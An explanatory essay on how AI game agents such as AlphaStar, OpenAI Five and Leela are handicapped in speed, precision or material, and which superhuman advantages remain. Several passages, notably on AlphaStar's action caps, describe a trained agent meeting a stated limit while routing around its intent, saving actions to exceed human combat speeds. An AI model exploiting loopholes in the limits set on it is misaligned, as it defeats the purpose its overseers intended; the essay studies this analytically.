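# What stays superhuman when an AI agent's speed and precision are capped

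## Limits on speed and precision, and what they leave open

Programs that play games against people often do so under limits meant to keep them near human speed. One example is OpenAI Five, which OpenAI trained to play the team video game Dota 2. For four days in April 2019, anyone could play against it online. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that the program's average reaction time was 217 milliseconds, close to the roughly 250 a person needs to respond to something they see, and that it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. That figure slightly overstates its record, because OpenAI counted a game as won when the human team abandoned it, which happened 3,140 times. Excluding those games, the program still won about 99%.

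Some of that margin may have come from speed, because Berner and colleagues think people take longer than 250 milliseconds to react in the middle of a Dota game. But the central claim in this subject is that a cap limits only the dimension it names. The cap on reaction time did not limit how much of the map the program took in at once, how well its five characters acted together, or how many games it had already played.

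Designers tend to cap speed and precision because both are easy to measure. A *mechanical limit* caps how an agent acts (its rate, delay, precision or number of steps) but does not restrict what it decides. A *residual advantage* is a superhuman strength that remains once the agent meets the stated limits. Residual advantages matter most in an *optimised agent*, which designers train, or find by search, to score as high as possible on an objective within set limits. Training pushes such an agent towards a higher score by any route the limits leave open, and it does not favour the route a person would take unless the designers add something to the objective.

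### The games and the measures

Most of the early evidence comes from four games: chess, Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2. In chess and Go, two players take turns and both see the whole board. A chess player has about 35 legal moves to choose from on average, and a Go player has about 250. StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game without turns, and each player commands many units at once. In Dota 2, two teams of five fight to destroy the main building in each other's base. Each player controls a single character (a "hero"), and a team sees only what is within sight of its own units and buildings.

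An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. It can be written as a function π(a | o₁, …, oₜ), which gives the probability of each action a after the observations o₁ to oₜ. OpenAI Five's policy was a neural network with about 159 million adjustable numbers. Several times a second, it took in the state of the game, assigned a probability to each available action, and selected one at random according to those probabilities.

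That policy came from *self-play*, training in which an agent improves by playing against copies or earlier versions of itself. OpenAI Five started from random behaviour and played its current self in 80% of its training games and older versions in the other 20%. OpenAI (2018) stressed that it used no records of human games. The team did use its own knowledge of Dota to choose what to reward, and it scripted the order in which heroes bought items. But it never showed the network how people play, so any resemblance to human habits had to arise because those habits win games.

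The usual measure of a player's speed in real-time strategy is *actions per minute* (APM), and *effective APM* leaves out redundant commands, such as repeated clicks on the same spot. APM matters in StarCraft because so many units need orders, but in Dota 2, according to Berner and colleagues, reaction time is the measure of dexterity that matters. OpenAI reported that an earlier version of OpenAI Five averaged 150 to 170 APM, with a theoretical maximum of 450. The maximum was 450 because the game advances 30 frames a second and the agent acted on every fourth frame, or 7.5 times a second. An agent can meet a limit on average APM and still break a limit on peak APM.

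*Reaction delay* is the time between an event and the earliest action that can respond to it. In the final OpenAI Five, it also came from the way the system processed frames. The network received frames in groups of four, and the game ran for another four frames while the network computed its response to each group. An event could fall anywhere in a group, so the response came five to eight frames later, or 167 to 267 milliseconds. The delay brought reaction times closer to a human's and saved computation, both of which OpenAI wanted.

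The last term is the *observation channel*, the form in which an agent receives the state of its world, such as the pixels on a screen, a camera view, or a structured list of facts. OpenAI Five received a list of around 16,000 values at every step.

### Limits on acting, on perceiving and on effort

Caps on rate, delay and precision limit how the agent acts once it has decided what to do.

Limiting an agent's perception changes what information it receives. DeepMind set such a limit on AlphaStar, its StarCraft II agent, around the start of 2019. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) reports that AlphaStar at first observed the whole map at once, except for areas the game hides from every player. For a later live match, its developers made it move a camera from region to region, much as a person does.

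Limits on total effort cap how much an agent may do or compute before it has to produce a result. Chess sites have long weakened their engines by restricting how many moves ahead they may search. An *action budget* is another limit of this kind. It caps the actions, tool calls, tokens (the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes) or hours that an agent may use on a task.

In the terms above, limits on acting and caps on the number of steps are mechanical limits, but restrictions on perceiving are not. A designer who has imposed every mechanical limit may therefore have left perception unrestricted.

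In November 2025 Elon Musk challenged T1, the reigning world champions at League of Legends (a team game similar to Dota 2), to play Grok 5, a model from his company xAI. According to International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker*, Grok would watch the monitor through a camera, with eyesight no better than 20/20, and would react and click no faster than a professional player. By April 2026 the two sides had not confirmed a date. These terms are stricter than those OpenAI Five played under, because they limit the model's vision as well as its reaction and clicking speed. They don't limit how many practice games the model may play beforehand or how closely its five characters may coordinate.

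One kind of limit can make another more restrictive, which slightly complicates the claim that a cap bounds only what it names. Once AlphaStar had to move a camera, it had to use actions to look around. If those camera movements count towards a cap on actions per minute (APM), the cap is more restrictive than it was when AlphaStar could view the whole map without using actions. The cap still doesn't limit an advantage that requires no extra looking or clicking, such as a better opening plan.

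### What a person could do and what a person would do

People who ask for a human-like agent may want behaviour *within human ability*, which a person could produce, or behaviour *typical of humans*, which a person would produce in that situation. Limits on speed and precision aim at the first, and may or may not help with the second. Even a single chess move can be one that a person could make but would not.

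In a 2017 game against the chess engine Stockfish, DeepMind's AlphaZero used its 26th move to retreat its queen to h1, in the corner, which The Spectator Australia described as "possibly the worst square on the board". On an empty board a queen attacks 27 squares from the centre and 21 from the corner, the minimum for any square. Graepel, Lillicrap and colleagues (2017) presented AlphaZero as a general form of the self-play method that had already produced superhuman Go. Hardly anyone would have chosen the queen move, though any beginner could have put the piece there. The move needed no speed or precision, so no mechanical limit could have prevented it.

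A person may be able to perform each act in an agent's record but not match the record as a whole, so a single act is a narrow test of ability. For example, a person could make any single move that a strong chess engine makes, but not all of them, game after game. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) calls modern engines "decisively superhuman", and that description does not depend on how fast they move the pieces.

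Typicality is harder to judge by eye, as conflicting impressions of AlphaZero show. DeepMind (2018) described its style as "unconstrained by the norms of human play", and MIT Technology Review quoted Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, calling it "almost alien". Yet the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov was pleased to find the style dynamic, much like his own, and McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) note in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* that many commentators thought AlphaZero more human than the engines before it.

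McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg scored chess programs on how often they predicted the moves people had made in real online games, rather than on how well the programs played. They tested 15 versions of Stockfish, each limited to a different search depth, on players of many strengths. The weak versions were not the best at predicting weak players. Stronger versions predicted better for players at almost every level, even though the strongest played far better chess than the people whose moves it was predicting. Limiting the search depth made the engine easier to beat but did not make its choices more human.

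Researchers also handicapped Leela, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design, by using versions from earlier in its self-play training. These versions matched human moves more often than depth-limited Stockfish did, but each matched players of all skill levels about equally well, so a less trained Leela was not a model of a less skilled person.

Changing the objective did work. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a network of the same general kind on human games, with no search, and called it Maia. Each of its nine versions learned from players in one rating band and predicted best near that band. Maia is a *human reference policy*, a model of what people do in a situation, learned from records of human behaviour. Its latest successor, Maia-3, predicts the human move 57.1% of the time in tests by Monroe and colleagues. *Matilda* (2026), a paper on human-guided chess search, treats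 Maia-3 as the most accurate predictor now available. For Go, *Matilda* uses a network that imitates human players in the same way.

A predictor that scores 57.1% still misses more than four moves in ten. Some of these misses are unavoidable, because two players of equal strength often choose different moves in the same position, and a predictor that names one move cannot match both. The score also comes only from fast games on one website, excluding the first ten moves and everything after a player's clock first dropped below 30 seconds. Anyone who uses "typical of humans" as a standard therefore has to say which humans they mean.

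Typical human behavior is also a poor standard for judging single acts. When DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, commentators focused on its move 37. Canaan and colleagues report that AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing that move at close to one in ten million. It gave about the same estimate for move 78, which Lee Sedol played, so a rule against untypical moves would have disqualified him as well. Rare choices are evidence about an agent only when there are enough of them to compare their frequency with that of rare choices by people.

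### Where an advantage can remain

When an AI agent's speed and precision are capped, the advantages it may still have over people are perception, coordination, experience, memory, tirelessness, strategies unfamiliar to people, and exhaustive exploitation of the rules. An agent may have all of these or none.

Sport offers little guidance on what to do about the advantages an AI agent keeps when its speed and precision are capped. Canaan and colleagues point out that contests between people openly regulate bodies and equipment, with weight classes and bans on certain drugs, and treat most other differences as skill. People praise a player who knows more openings than her opponent or stays calmer under pressure, but they may see the same superiority in a machine as unfair.

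## What handicapped matches between AI and humans were meant to show

DeepMind treated AlphaStar's modest speed as evidence of its skill. In December 2018 the program beat two professional StarCraft II players, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. In its announcement of the results, *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind reported that the program averaged 277 actions per minute, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, with an average reaction delay of 350 milliseconds. It concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions "rather than superior click-rate".

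The inference runs like this:

1. The machine acted no faster than the person.
2. The machine won.
3. So the machine won because it made better decisions.

The conclusion also assumes that the two sides differed in no important way apart from speed and the quality of their decisions, though people who make this argument tend not to say so. DeepMind did check one other difference, and reported that, on its internal ratings, the version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera was almost as strong as the one that didn't.

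TLO was also at a disadvantage because he specialises in Zerg, one of the game's three races, but had to play as Protoss, the only race AlphaStar played. Korzekwa (2019) points out in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* that the two professionals met a different agent in every game. Training had pushed each agent towards its own mix of units, so TLO and MaNa had little chance to learn their opponent's habits, as a person can over five games against the same one. Even the claim about speed was doubtful, because DeepMind later acknowledged that AlphaStar's bursts of effective APM sometimes exceeded both players'.

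It may also be impossible to separate speed from decision-making. A former semi-professional StarCraft player, replying to Korzekwa online, argued that professionals can click far faster than they do in a fight, but are limited by the time they need to work out what to do. He compared it to playing speed chess against AlphaZero, where a person would lose badly despite being able to move the pieces quickly enough. If he is right, a cap on APM equalises physical speed but still lets the AI think faster.

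Whether fast thinking distorts the comparison or is part of the skill depends on what one wants to know. Korzekwa wants to set it aside because, he argues, everyone already knows that computers are fast, and the interesting question is whether they can make better decisions without relying on speed or on keeping track of more things at once. The semi-professional thinks being good at StarCraft means computing the right action quickly, so the two could agree on all the match data and still disagree about what AlphaStar had demonstrated.

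One way around this is to give the person more time. In *Did AlphaStar just click faster?*, an online discussion of the matches, a commenter suggested playing StarCraft at a tenth of its normal speed, as the equivalent of slow chess. The machine would still think faster, but the person would no longer have to choose several actions a second.

### Four reasons to handicap a machine

How strict a limit should be, and what else has to be equal, depends on why the designer imposes it.

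In another exchange under Korzekwa's analysis, one commenter contrasted limits that mirror a human player in every respect with limits that make the machine's play interesting to watch. Another replied that the whole conversation about fairness was misguided. In his view, an APM limiter exists to make the measurement more valid by removing confounding factors (other differences that could explain the result).

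When the aim is measurement, a cap does not have to match human ability exactly, so a designer who is unsure how fast people can play can set it clearly below any plausible human maximum. A win under that cap is stronger evidence that speed was not the cause, but a loss is hard to interpret because the cap itself may have caused it. The experimenter also has to equalise any other confounders or show that they were too small to matter.

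Fairness requires a closer match, because a cap can be unfair to either side. It also depends on what players and spectators regard as part of the contest. In Korzekwa's informal survey, which had 20 usable responses, people judged the AlphaStar matches unfair in the program's favour. They rated its peak APM and its freedom from camera control as the two most important factors in the result against MaNa. People might still reasonably object to either factor even if an experiment showed that it had made no difference to the score.

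Makers of commercial games instead want an opponent that people find believable and enjoy playing. The scripted bots in the 1999 shooter Quake III Arena have five skill levels, with settings for aggression, vengefulness and how readily they lie in wait, as well as for reaction time and aim. The bots read the full game state and map layout directly, which no human player can do. That would ruin a match meant to measure skill, but it need not spoil the game for players if the bot doesn't act in ways that reveal what it knows. A believable opponent has to behave as humans typically do, including making plausible mistakes, and it has to lose often enough to be fun.

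The last purpose is to find strategies that people can learn from. TLO said that AlphaStar had shown him strategies he hadn't thought of. But a machine's strategy may depend on its precision. AlphaStar built large numbers of Stalkers, a standard Protoss unit, and controlled them so well that it overcame their usual weakness against another unit, the Immortal. Irpan (2019) thought this plan might work only with superhuman control. He was more open to AlphaStar's habit of building extra workers. The extra workers delay a player's first expansion but leave some to spare when the enemy raids, and building them takes no special dexterity.

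A designer who wants learnable strategies therefore has to impose the limit during training, at a level the intended learners can reach. A cap at professional speed would be too loose if the learners are amateurs. The cap can also be much harsher than any human limit, since the contest doesn't have to be even for this purpose. The commenter who cared about interesting play proposed a single handicap, a signal delay of 400 to 500 milliseconds, reasoning that an agent with such a lag would have to plan ahead and could gain little from perfect clicking.

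### Impairing a trained agent or retraining it

To test whether an agent won because of its reflexes, experimenters can handicap the finished agent or train a new one under the cap. DeepMind did both in a modified version of Quake III Arena.

The game was Capture the Flag, in which two teams score by carrying the opposing team's flag back to their own base. Players can tag an opponent with a gadget, which sends that opponent back to base. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained a population of 30 agents that saw the game as a first-person picture, 84 pixels square, and acted through a simulated gamepad 15 times a second. In a tournament with 40 people experienced in such games, a team of two agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a team of two people.

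The agents were much quicker and more accurate at short range, but people saw a sharper image, had finer controls and were better at long range.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average time from an opponent's appearance to an attempted tag | 258 ms | 559 ms |
| Average time to a successful tag | 233 ms | 627 ms |
| Tagging accuracy | 80% | 48% |
| Share of tags made at long range | 0.5% | 17% |

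To see how much tagging mattered, Jaderberg and colleagues randomly discarded some of the trained agents' tag actions. The agents then played teams of scripted bots from the middle of five skill levels. A discarded tag counts as a failed attempt and delays the next successful one, so the researchers could study both accuracy and response time this way.

When Jaderberg and colleagues cut the agents' accuracy from 80% to 40%, which is below the human figure, their chance of winning fell from 100% to 90%. At about human accuracy, the agents still won more often than people did, although their average margin in flags was comparable to people's. The researchers found no effect on the chance of winning when response times averaged up to 375 milliseconds. At 448 milliseconds, the agents won 85% of the time.

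This result is weaker evidence than it may seem. The impaired agents still took only 448 milliseconds on average, compared with 627 for people, and the method could not slow them much further because discarding more than nine tags in ten stopped having the intended effect on response time. The agents were also better than they needed to be to beat these bots, so they could have played noticeably worse without winning fewer games. And discarding tags is a crude imitation of slow reactions, because it delayed only the agents' shots. They still saw opponents, turned and dodged as quickly as before.

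The results are also biased in the other direction, because the agents had learned to play with tags that worked and had no chance to adapt when most of them stopped working. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore treat the results as a lower bound on how well agents with these handicaps could play.

In *Capture the Flag*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) trained new agents that saw the game with a built-in delay of 267 milliseconds. If that delay added to the 258 milliseconds the original agents took to attempt a tag, the total would be 525, close to the 559 that humans took. Strong human players won 21% of their games against the delayed agents, and intermediate players won 12%. Professional testers who were looking for weaknesses won 30%. The delayed agents tagged about as often as people did, but they captured, picked up and recovered flags more often.

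Impairing a trained agent leaves its policy fixed, so the results can help explain why that particular agent won. If its results barely change, it did not need the lost ability against those opponents. If they collapse, the experimenter can't tell whether the agent needed the ability or was just unused to playing without it. Retraining avoids this problem because the agent learns with the handicap from the start. If the retrained agent wins, a winning policy exists under the cap and training can find it. But the new agent may play quite differently from the old one, so its success does not explain why the old one won.

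The delayed agents are good evidence that a machine can beat people at this game without superhuman reactions. They are weaker evidence that it wins through judgement, since teamwork, navigation and practice could all have contributed. In the 2018 tournament, each person played two games against bots and then seven in mixed teams, and was not allowed to talk to teammates. The agents had trained on about 450,000 games.

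In a further experiment in 2018, two professional testers, who were free to talk, played against a pair of the original agents on one fixed map. After six hours they could win consistently, having studied the agents' usual routes, drawn maps, and coordinated their captures to avoid those routes. When Jaderberg and colleagues switched to a new map for every game, the same testers won only 25% of the time. The agents reacted equally fast in both cases, but the result still depended on whether people could use what they had learned about the map and their opponents.

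### What the StarCraft matches could rule out

StarCraft II saves every command each player gives in a replay file, but separating speed from skill was still harder than Korzekwa expected. The total number of actions means little, because some are precise orders in a battle, some are routine orders to produce new units, and some do nothing. To find out how fast people play when precision matters, he examined 15 replays of professional games and judged by eye which stretches were mostly combat. He was still unsure where the human limit lay, because players often mixed battle orders with routine ones.

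He concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, but that its critics were too confident of this. He thought a few months of study and purpose-built software would bring him closer to an answer, though some uncertainty would remain about what counts as human performance. He also expected the problem to get worse outside games, since driving has no simple condition for winning and novels have no clear measure of quality.

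The matches are still informative, even though the comparison is hard. The opening post of *Did AlphaStar just click faster?* granted that AlphaStar may have had a physical advantage no human could match, but pointed out that earlier StarCraft bots with no limit on APM had not come close to professional level. Elsewhere, an administrator of StarCraft bot leagues reported that bots exceeding 70,000 APM had still lost to bots with better judgement. So speed alone was not enough to beat a professional, and whatever DeepMind had added must have mattered.

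This rules out the explanation that AlphaStar won on speed alone. But it may still have needed its speed, and the same decisions made at a human pace might have lost. An impairment test like the one Jaderberg and colleagues ran could check this by having the agents that beat MaNa play again at a slower speed, with nothing else changed.

Korzekwa's reading is that either AI can plan over long periods, balance competing priorities and develop tactics that work, or a task that seems to require these abilities can be done without much of them. The evidence doesn't support much more than that. The complaint about speed fits the second possibility rather well. If perfect control lets Stalkers beat the units meant to counter them, a player with that control needs less of the strategy that other players depend on.

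### Chess with a piece missing

Chess has an older kind of handicap, called "odds", in which the stronger side starts without one of its pieces. When a machine gives odds, it starts from a weaker position but keeps its full speed and precision. Odds also avoid much of the difficulty of calibrating a handicap, because everyone can see which piece is missing.

Most of the recent matches involve special versions of Leela. On 30 March 2024, the grandmaster David Navara played Leela at knight odds. Sadler (2024), in *GM David Navara*, traces the match to the program's "contempt" feature, which lets an engine account for how much weaker its opponent is. Leela's developers have since built a family of odds bots, including one trained specifically to play without its queen. Awonder Liang, a grandmaster with an international rating of 2687, also arranged a rapid match at knight odds. According to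 the announcement, *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, nobody had yet managed even a level score against the knight-odds bot at any time limit.

Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's strongest players of fast chess, has played the Leela bot at three handicaps. According to Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, he drew a match at queen odds in bullet chess, the fastest form of the game. In blitz, which allows a few minutes each, he lost 14–2 at knight odds and 9.5–4.5 at rook odds. He had expected the rook to make more of a difference, but the bot was running on better hardware by then.

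People have done better in slower games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) announced a knight-odds match at classical time limits, which give each side hours to think. Benjamin, a former US champion, was rated 2473, well below Liang. He led 4–3 with one game to play, guaranteeing him at least a tie, according to a message quoted in Blass's *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). Benjamin did far better than the higher-rated Nakamura had done at the same odds with less time. One would expect this if much of Leela's advantage in blitz comes from speed, but the two matches had different players and perhaps different versions of the bot. A better test would have the same people play the same bot at several time limits.

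The organisers have kept raising the handicap. In November 2025, 19 strong players met in Jerusalem to play the bots at classical time limits, mostly with Leela a rook down. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes precautions against cheating and prize money for wins and draws, so that players took their games seriously. A similar event several years earlier had used the engine Komodo and only knight odds. By March 2026, Leela Chess Zero was offering $300 to the first titled player to make a winning score over 30 consecutive games against a bot that gives up its queen for a knight (*Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess*, 2026). Players needed an established blitz rating above 2500 to qualify. A challenge with the bot two knights down followed.

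Removing a piece also affects the human player. Grandmasters rely heavily on familiar patterns, and a board with a knight missing from the start is less familiar, so some chess players think the true handicap is a little smaller than a knight. Preparation can instead help the human. In *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*, a Lichess user describes beating the bot with an old gambit line, which a player facing the bot for the first time would not have prepared.

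Material odds measure how large a machine's advantage is. If Leela can give Nakamura a rook in blitz and still win comfortably, its advantage over him at that speed is worth more than a rook. Material odds are much less useful for finding the source of the advantage, because Leela keeps its fast calculation, its training and its freedom from fatigue, any of which may make up for the missing piece. A cap on speed can remove one suspected cause of a win, but it doesn't measure how much of the machine's advantage is left.

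## Caps on action rate and reaction time, and how agents spend them

DeepMind had already capped AlphaStar's actions per minute (APM) in December 2018, when the program won all ten of its games against TLO and MaNa. The caps applied over periods of 5, 15, 30 and 60 seconds, and DeepMind took their values from statistics on human players. The software dropped any action that exceeded a cap.

| Period | Limit in APM | Actions allowed in the period |
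|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 600 | 50 |
| 15 seconds | 400 | 100 |
| 30 seconds | 320 | 160 |
| 60 seconds | 300 | 300 |

These caps limit how many actions an agent can take within a window of time. Suppose each window slides, so that it always covers the most recent stretch of play. When the agent issues an action, the software discards it if the agent has already carried out 50 in the past 5 seconds. It makes similar checks for the past 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Fixed windows make the caps looser, because an agent can take 50 actions at the end of one 5-second window and 50 more at the start of the next.

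The caps don't control how an agent spreads its actions within a window. It could use all 50 in one second, a rate of 3,000 APM, as long as it did nothing for the other four. StarCraft II itself slows this down, because the game advances in steps of 45 milliseconds. An agent that gives one order per step needs 2.25 seconds to give 50, which is still about 1,300 APM.

### Saving actions for a fight

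The longer windows favour an agent that has acted less beforehand. An agent that has acted at a steady 300 APM for the past minute has used its whole 60-second allowance when a fight breaks out. It can act only as fast as its old actions drop out of the window, so it has to fight at 300 APM. Under the same caps, an agent that has been acting at 180 APM has 120 actions left. It can fight the first five seconds at 600 APM and the next five at 420, before the 15-second cap slows it further.

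Actions also matter more during a fight, when a single order can save a unit or finish off an enemy one. A base needs few orders when little is happening.

AlphaStar could learn to play this way because it set its own pace. With each action, its network also chose how many game steps to wait before observing the game again. It first learned these waits by imitating human replays, then adjusted them through reinforcement learning (trial and error based on the results of games). If acting less before a fight helped agents win it, training would have reinforced the habit without anyone having to program it.

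### What the replays show

Korzekwa found this pattern in AlphaStar's second game against MaNa. Over the whole game, AlphaStar averaged 180 APM and MaNa 270. (DeepMind's published averages are higher, but they include other games.) In their busiest five seconds, AlphaStar reached 495 APM and MaNa 615, so AlphaStar looks slower on both measures.

But the two peaks came at different moments. MaNa peaked early in the game, while switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving orders to either. Korzekwa wasn't sure why, but thought he might have been warming up his fingers. AlphaStar peaked during the battle that probably won it the game. It was moving its army into MaNa's base in a tight group, concentrating fire on the most vulnerable defenders and lifting others off the ground to disable them, while giving a few orders at its own base.

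He used 15 professional replays for comparison, each with at least one player whom StarCraft fans on Reddit had named as exceptionally fast. For each player he recorded the three highest five-second peaks and two to four other five-second stretches of fighting.

Outside combat, professionals often reached 550 to 600 APM. In combat they mostly peaked between 200 and 350, with a few much higher figures. The highest figures seemed to include routine orders, so he couldn't say with confidence that anyone had exceeded 400 to 450 APM on combat orders alone. One player won with a combat peak of 215.

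In every game AlphaStar won against MaNa, its actions per minute (APM) peaked at about 500 or more during combat. Korzekwa found 14 occasions when it averaged over 400 APM for five seconds of fighting, and six when it stayed above 500 APM for more than five seconds.

He acknowledges several weaknesses in this analysis. He isn't an expert player, so he may have misjudged what counted as combat. His software misplaced events by a few seconds, which matters when the stretches are only five seconds long, and it left out some actions, such as camera movements. A five-second average also can't show a burst that lasted one second. On the other hand, he sought out fast players, so his sample should overstate how quickly professionals usually fight, and AlphaStar was still faster. I would not rely on the exact figures, but the gap is wide enough that modest errors wouldn't close it.

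### What a count of actions leaves out

Even if AlphaStar and MaNa had fought at the same APM, they would not have been equally fast, because people waste many of their actions. Korzekwa tested this by playing a game while clicking pointlessly as much as he could. His average rose from 50 to 130 APM, and he played about as well as before.

Top players inflate their APM in less obvious ways. Korzekwa describes ten seconds in which Serral, then one of the best players in the world, averaged 600 APM. About a third of those 100 actions came from holding down a key to turn one kind of unit into another. With the right settings, a keyboard can repeat a key more than 100 times a second, or 6,000 times a minute. DeepMind attributed TLO's average of 678 APM to rapid-fire hotkeys.

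This undermines the way DeepMind chose its caps. People reach their peak action rates partly by holding down keys, and DeepMind gave the same allowance to a program that could use it all for separate, exact orders. AlphaStar, which had learned from human replays, also wasted some actions. DeepMind's researchers pointed out that it often repeated its move commands, but Korzekwa saw no such waste in the bursts he examined.

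A count of actions also doesn't measure their precision. AlphaStar gave orders by naming units and map coordinates, so it never had to aim a mouse and couldn't press the wrong key. A person who wants to pull damaged units out of a crowd has to find them and click on them without selecting their neighbours.

Some viewers of the matches proposed making AlphaStar's clicks less accurate the faster it acted. A click made 100 milliseconds after the previous one would land at random over a wide area, while one made after ten seconds would land exactly on target. This would have forced AlphaStar to trade speed against accuracy, as people do, but DeepMind lowered its action rate instead.

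### The stricter cap of 2019

In the summer of 2019, a new version of AlphaStar played anonymously on StarCraft II's public European ladder, where players earn a rating by beating others of similar strength. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that this version could take at most 22 non-duplicate actions in a five-second window (264 a minute), down from 50. It also had to move a camera, and it played all three races instead of one.

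The game measures APM differently, so its figures can exceed 264. In the preprint, Vinyals and colleagues give averages for AlphaStar and for human ladder players. The published version gives the effective APM.

| Race | AlphaStar, APM | People, APM | AlphaStar, effective APM | People, effective APM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 200 | 260 | 183 | 174 |
| Protoss | 205 | 234 | 187 | 165 |
| Zerg | 259 | 317 | 211 | 205 |

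AlphaStar had a lower action rate than people when all actions were counted, but a slightly higher one when redundant actions were excluded. Roughly a third of people's actions were redundant, compared with less than a fifth of AlphaStar's.

AlphaStar's peaks were lower than people's in both total and effective actions per minute (APM). When playing Terran, for example, its effective APM stayed at or below 487 for 99.9% of the time, compared with 671 for people. But the highest effective APM for a human Zerg player was 4,166, which nobody could reach by making separate decisions. The effective count evidently still includes some actions from held-down keys, so human peaks are a generous standard for a machine.

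The cap seems to have curbed AlphaStar's bursts in battle. Before the paper came out, players shared replays of ladder games against opponents they believed to be AlphaStar. In the replays Korzekwa looked at, the program peaked at about 380 APM, outside combat. He didn't study these games as closely as the earlier ones.

DeepMind set the new limits in consultation with professional players and staff at Blizzard, which makes the game. TLO, who advised the team and co-authored the paper, approved the result. He found AlphaStar's control excellent and precise, but not beyond what a person could theoretically achieve. His opinion is useful because he had played the earlier version, but it isn't independent. He was also judging how the program felt to play against, and a small advantage in every fight might not feel superhuman.

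Under these limits, AlphaStar reached ratings of 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg, which placed it above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players. In its final evaluation, it won 25 of 30 games with Protoss and 18 of 30 with each of the other races.

This is a very strong record, but all three ratings are below TLO's own, which was 6,336 at the time. The version he met in December had beaten him 5–0, although he wasn't playing his usual race. DeepMind had changed the camera, the maps and the number of races as well as the cap, so it's impossible to tell from the ladder results whether AlphaStar had needed its speed.

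### Raising and lowering the cap

Vinyals and colleagues studied the cap by training agents with different action limits and keeping the rest of the set-up the same. They simplified the task to one map and one race and trained for less time than they had for the ladder. They rated each agent from 11,000 games against a set of test agents, on a scale where a bot that never acts scores zero.

| Cap, relative to the ladder version | Actions per five seconds | Rating |
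|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | about 2 | 1,145 |
| 25% | 5 or 6 | 1,419 |
| 50% | 11 | 1,536 |
| 100% | 22 | 1,540 |
| 200% | 44 | 1,411 |
| No cap | no limit | 1,392 |

Halving the cap had almost no effect on the agent's rating. Below that, the rating fell more steeply, but an agent limited to a tenth of the normal cap, about 26 actions a minute, still rated far above the game's built-in "elite" bot, which scored 603. So much of the agent's strength against other programs came from something besides speed. The test doesn't show how such a slow agent would do against professionals.

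Surprisingly, agents also got weaker when the cap was raised or removed. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agents may have focused more on refining their control of units in battle and less on learning a range of strategies. If so, a cap can make an agent stronger by steering its training away from easy wins through unit control.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. All the agents trained for the same number of steps. An agent that acts more often probably uses more steps per game, so the fast agents may have played fewer games, and with longer training they might have caught up. The gap of 148 points is also modest. By the paper's formula, it means the agent with the normal cap would beat the one with no cap in roughly three games out of five. The large number of test games makes each rating precise but doesn't show how much the ratings would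 change if DeepMind repeated the training.

Vinyals and colleagues also tried various caps on a version of AlphaStar trained only to imitate people. This version was better than 84% of ranked players, and the normal cap had no effect on its results. An agent that copies people at a human pace will seldom reach a limit set near that pace. The cap became important once DeepMind trained the agent to win.

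### Delaying an agent's reactions

An agent can't save up reaction time as it can save up actions, but it may be able to vary its delay. AlphaStar's delay averaged 350 milliseconds in December 2018. About 250 of those were a wait set by its network, and communication and computation took up the rest. At a critical moment, the network could have set a much shorter wait and reacted well under its average delay. In the 2019 version, the unavoidable delay was about 110 milliseconds and the wait set by the network averaged 370.

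A stricter design delays every action by the same amount. Researchers tested this in Super Smash Bros. Melee, a fighting game that runs at 60 frames a second, where a few frames can decide whether an attack lands. Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. Melee*, had earlier trained an agent by self-play with no added delay. It read both characters' positions and movements from the game's memory and could act 30 times a second. At two tournaments, it outscored each of the ten ranked professionals listed in the paper, with 65 knockouts to 36 in total.

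A human reaction time of 250 milliseconds lasts 15 frames in this game. *At Human Speed* (Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum, 2018) imposes a similar delay by putting a queue between the agent and the game. Each new action joins the back of the queue, and the game carries out the one at the front. With a queue of length d, every action takes effect exactly d steps after the agent chooses it.

Agents trained for a day against the game's hardest built-in opponent learned more slowly, and their scores fell sharply, as the delay rose from 0 to 250 milliseconds. Delay also reduced scores in five of six Atari games, with mixed results in the sixth.

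A delayed agent doesn't know what the situation will be when its action takes effect. Its character may by then be jumping, stunned or halfway through an attack, and the right move is different in each case. The agent could see which of its actions were still in the queue, so in principle it had enough information to predict the situation. But it had to learn what to do for every combination of situation and queue. With |A| possible actions and a delay of d steps, the queue multiplies the number of cases by |A|^d. The 2017 agent had 54 actions, so a delay of seven steps would multiply the cases by about 1.3 trillion.

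### Predicting the present

Firoiu and colleagues got around this by training a second network to predict how the game would change from one step to the next. Write P(s, a) for its prediction of the state that follows when the game is in state s and carries out action a. At time t the agent sees state sₜ, and the queue holds the actions aₜ₋d to aₜ₋₁. The method then has three steps:

1. Start from the state the agent can see, ŝ₀ = sₜ.
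2. Apply the queued actions in order, with ŝᵢ₊₁ = P(ŝᵢ, aₜ₋d₊ᵢ), until none are left.
3. Choose the new action as if the game were already in the predicted state ŝd.

The network learned by comparing its predictions with the states that followed. Firoiu and colleagues took the idea from human perception. The brain also seems to predict where moving objects are now, which helps people catch a ball despite their slow reactions.

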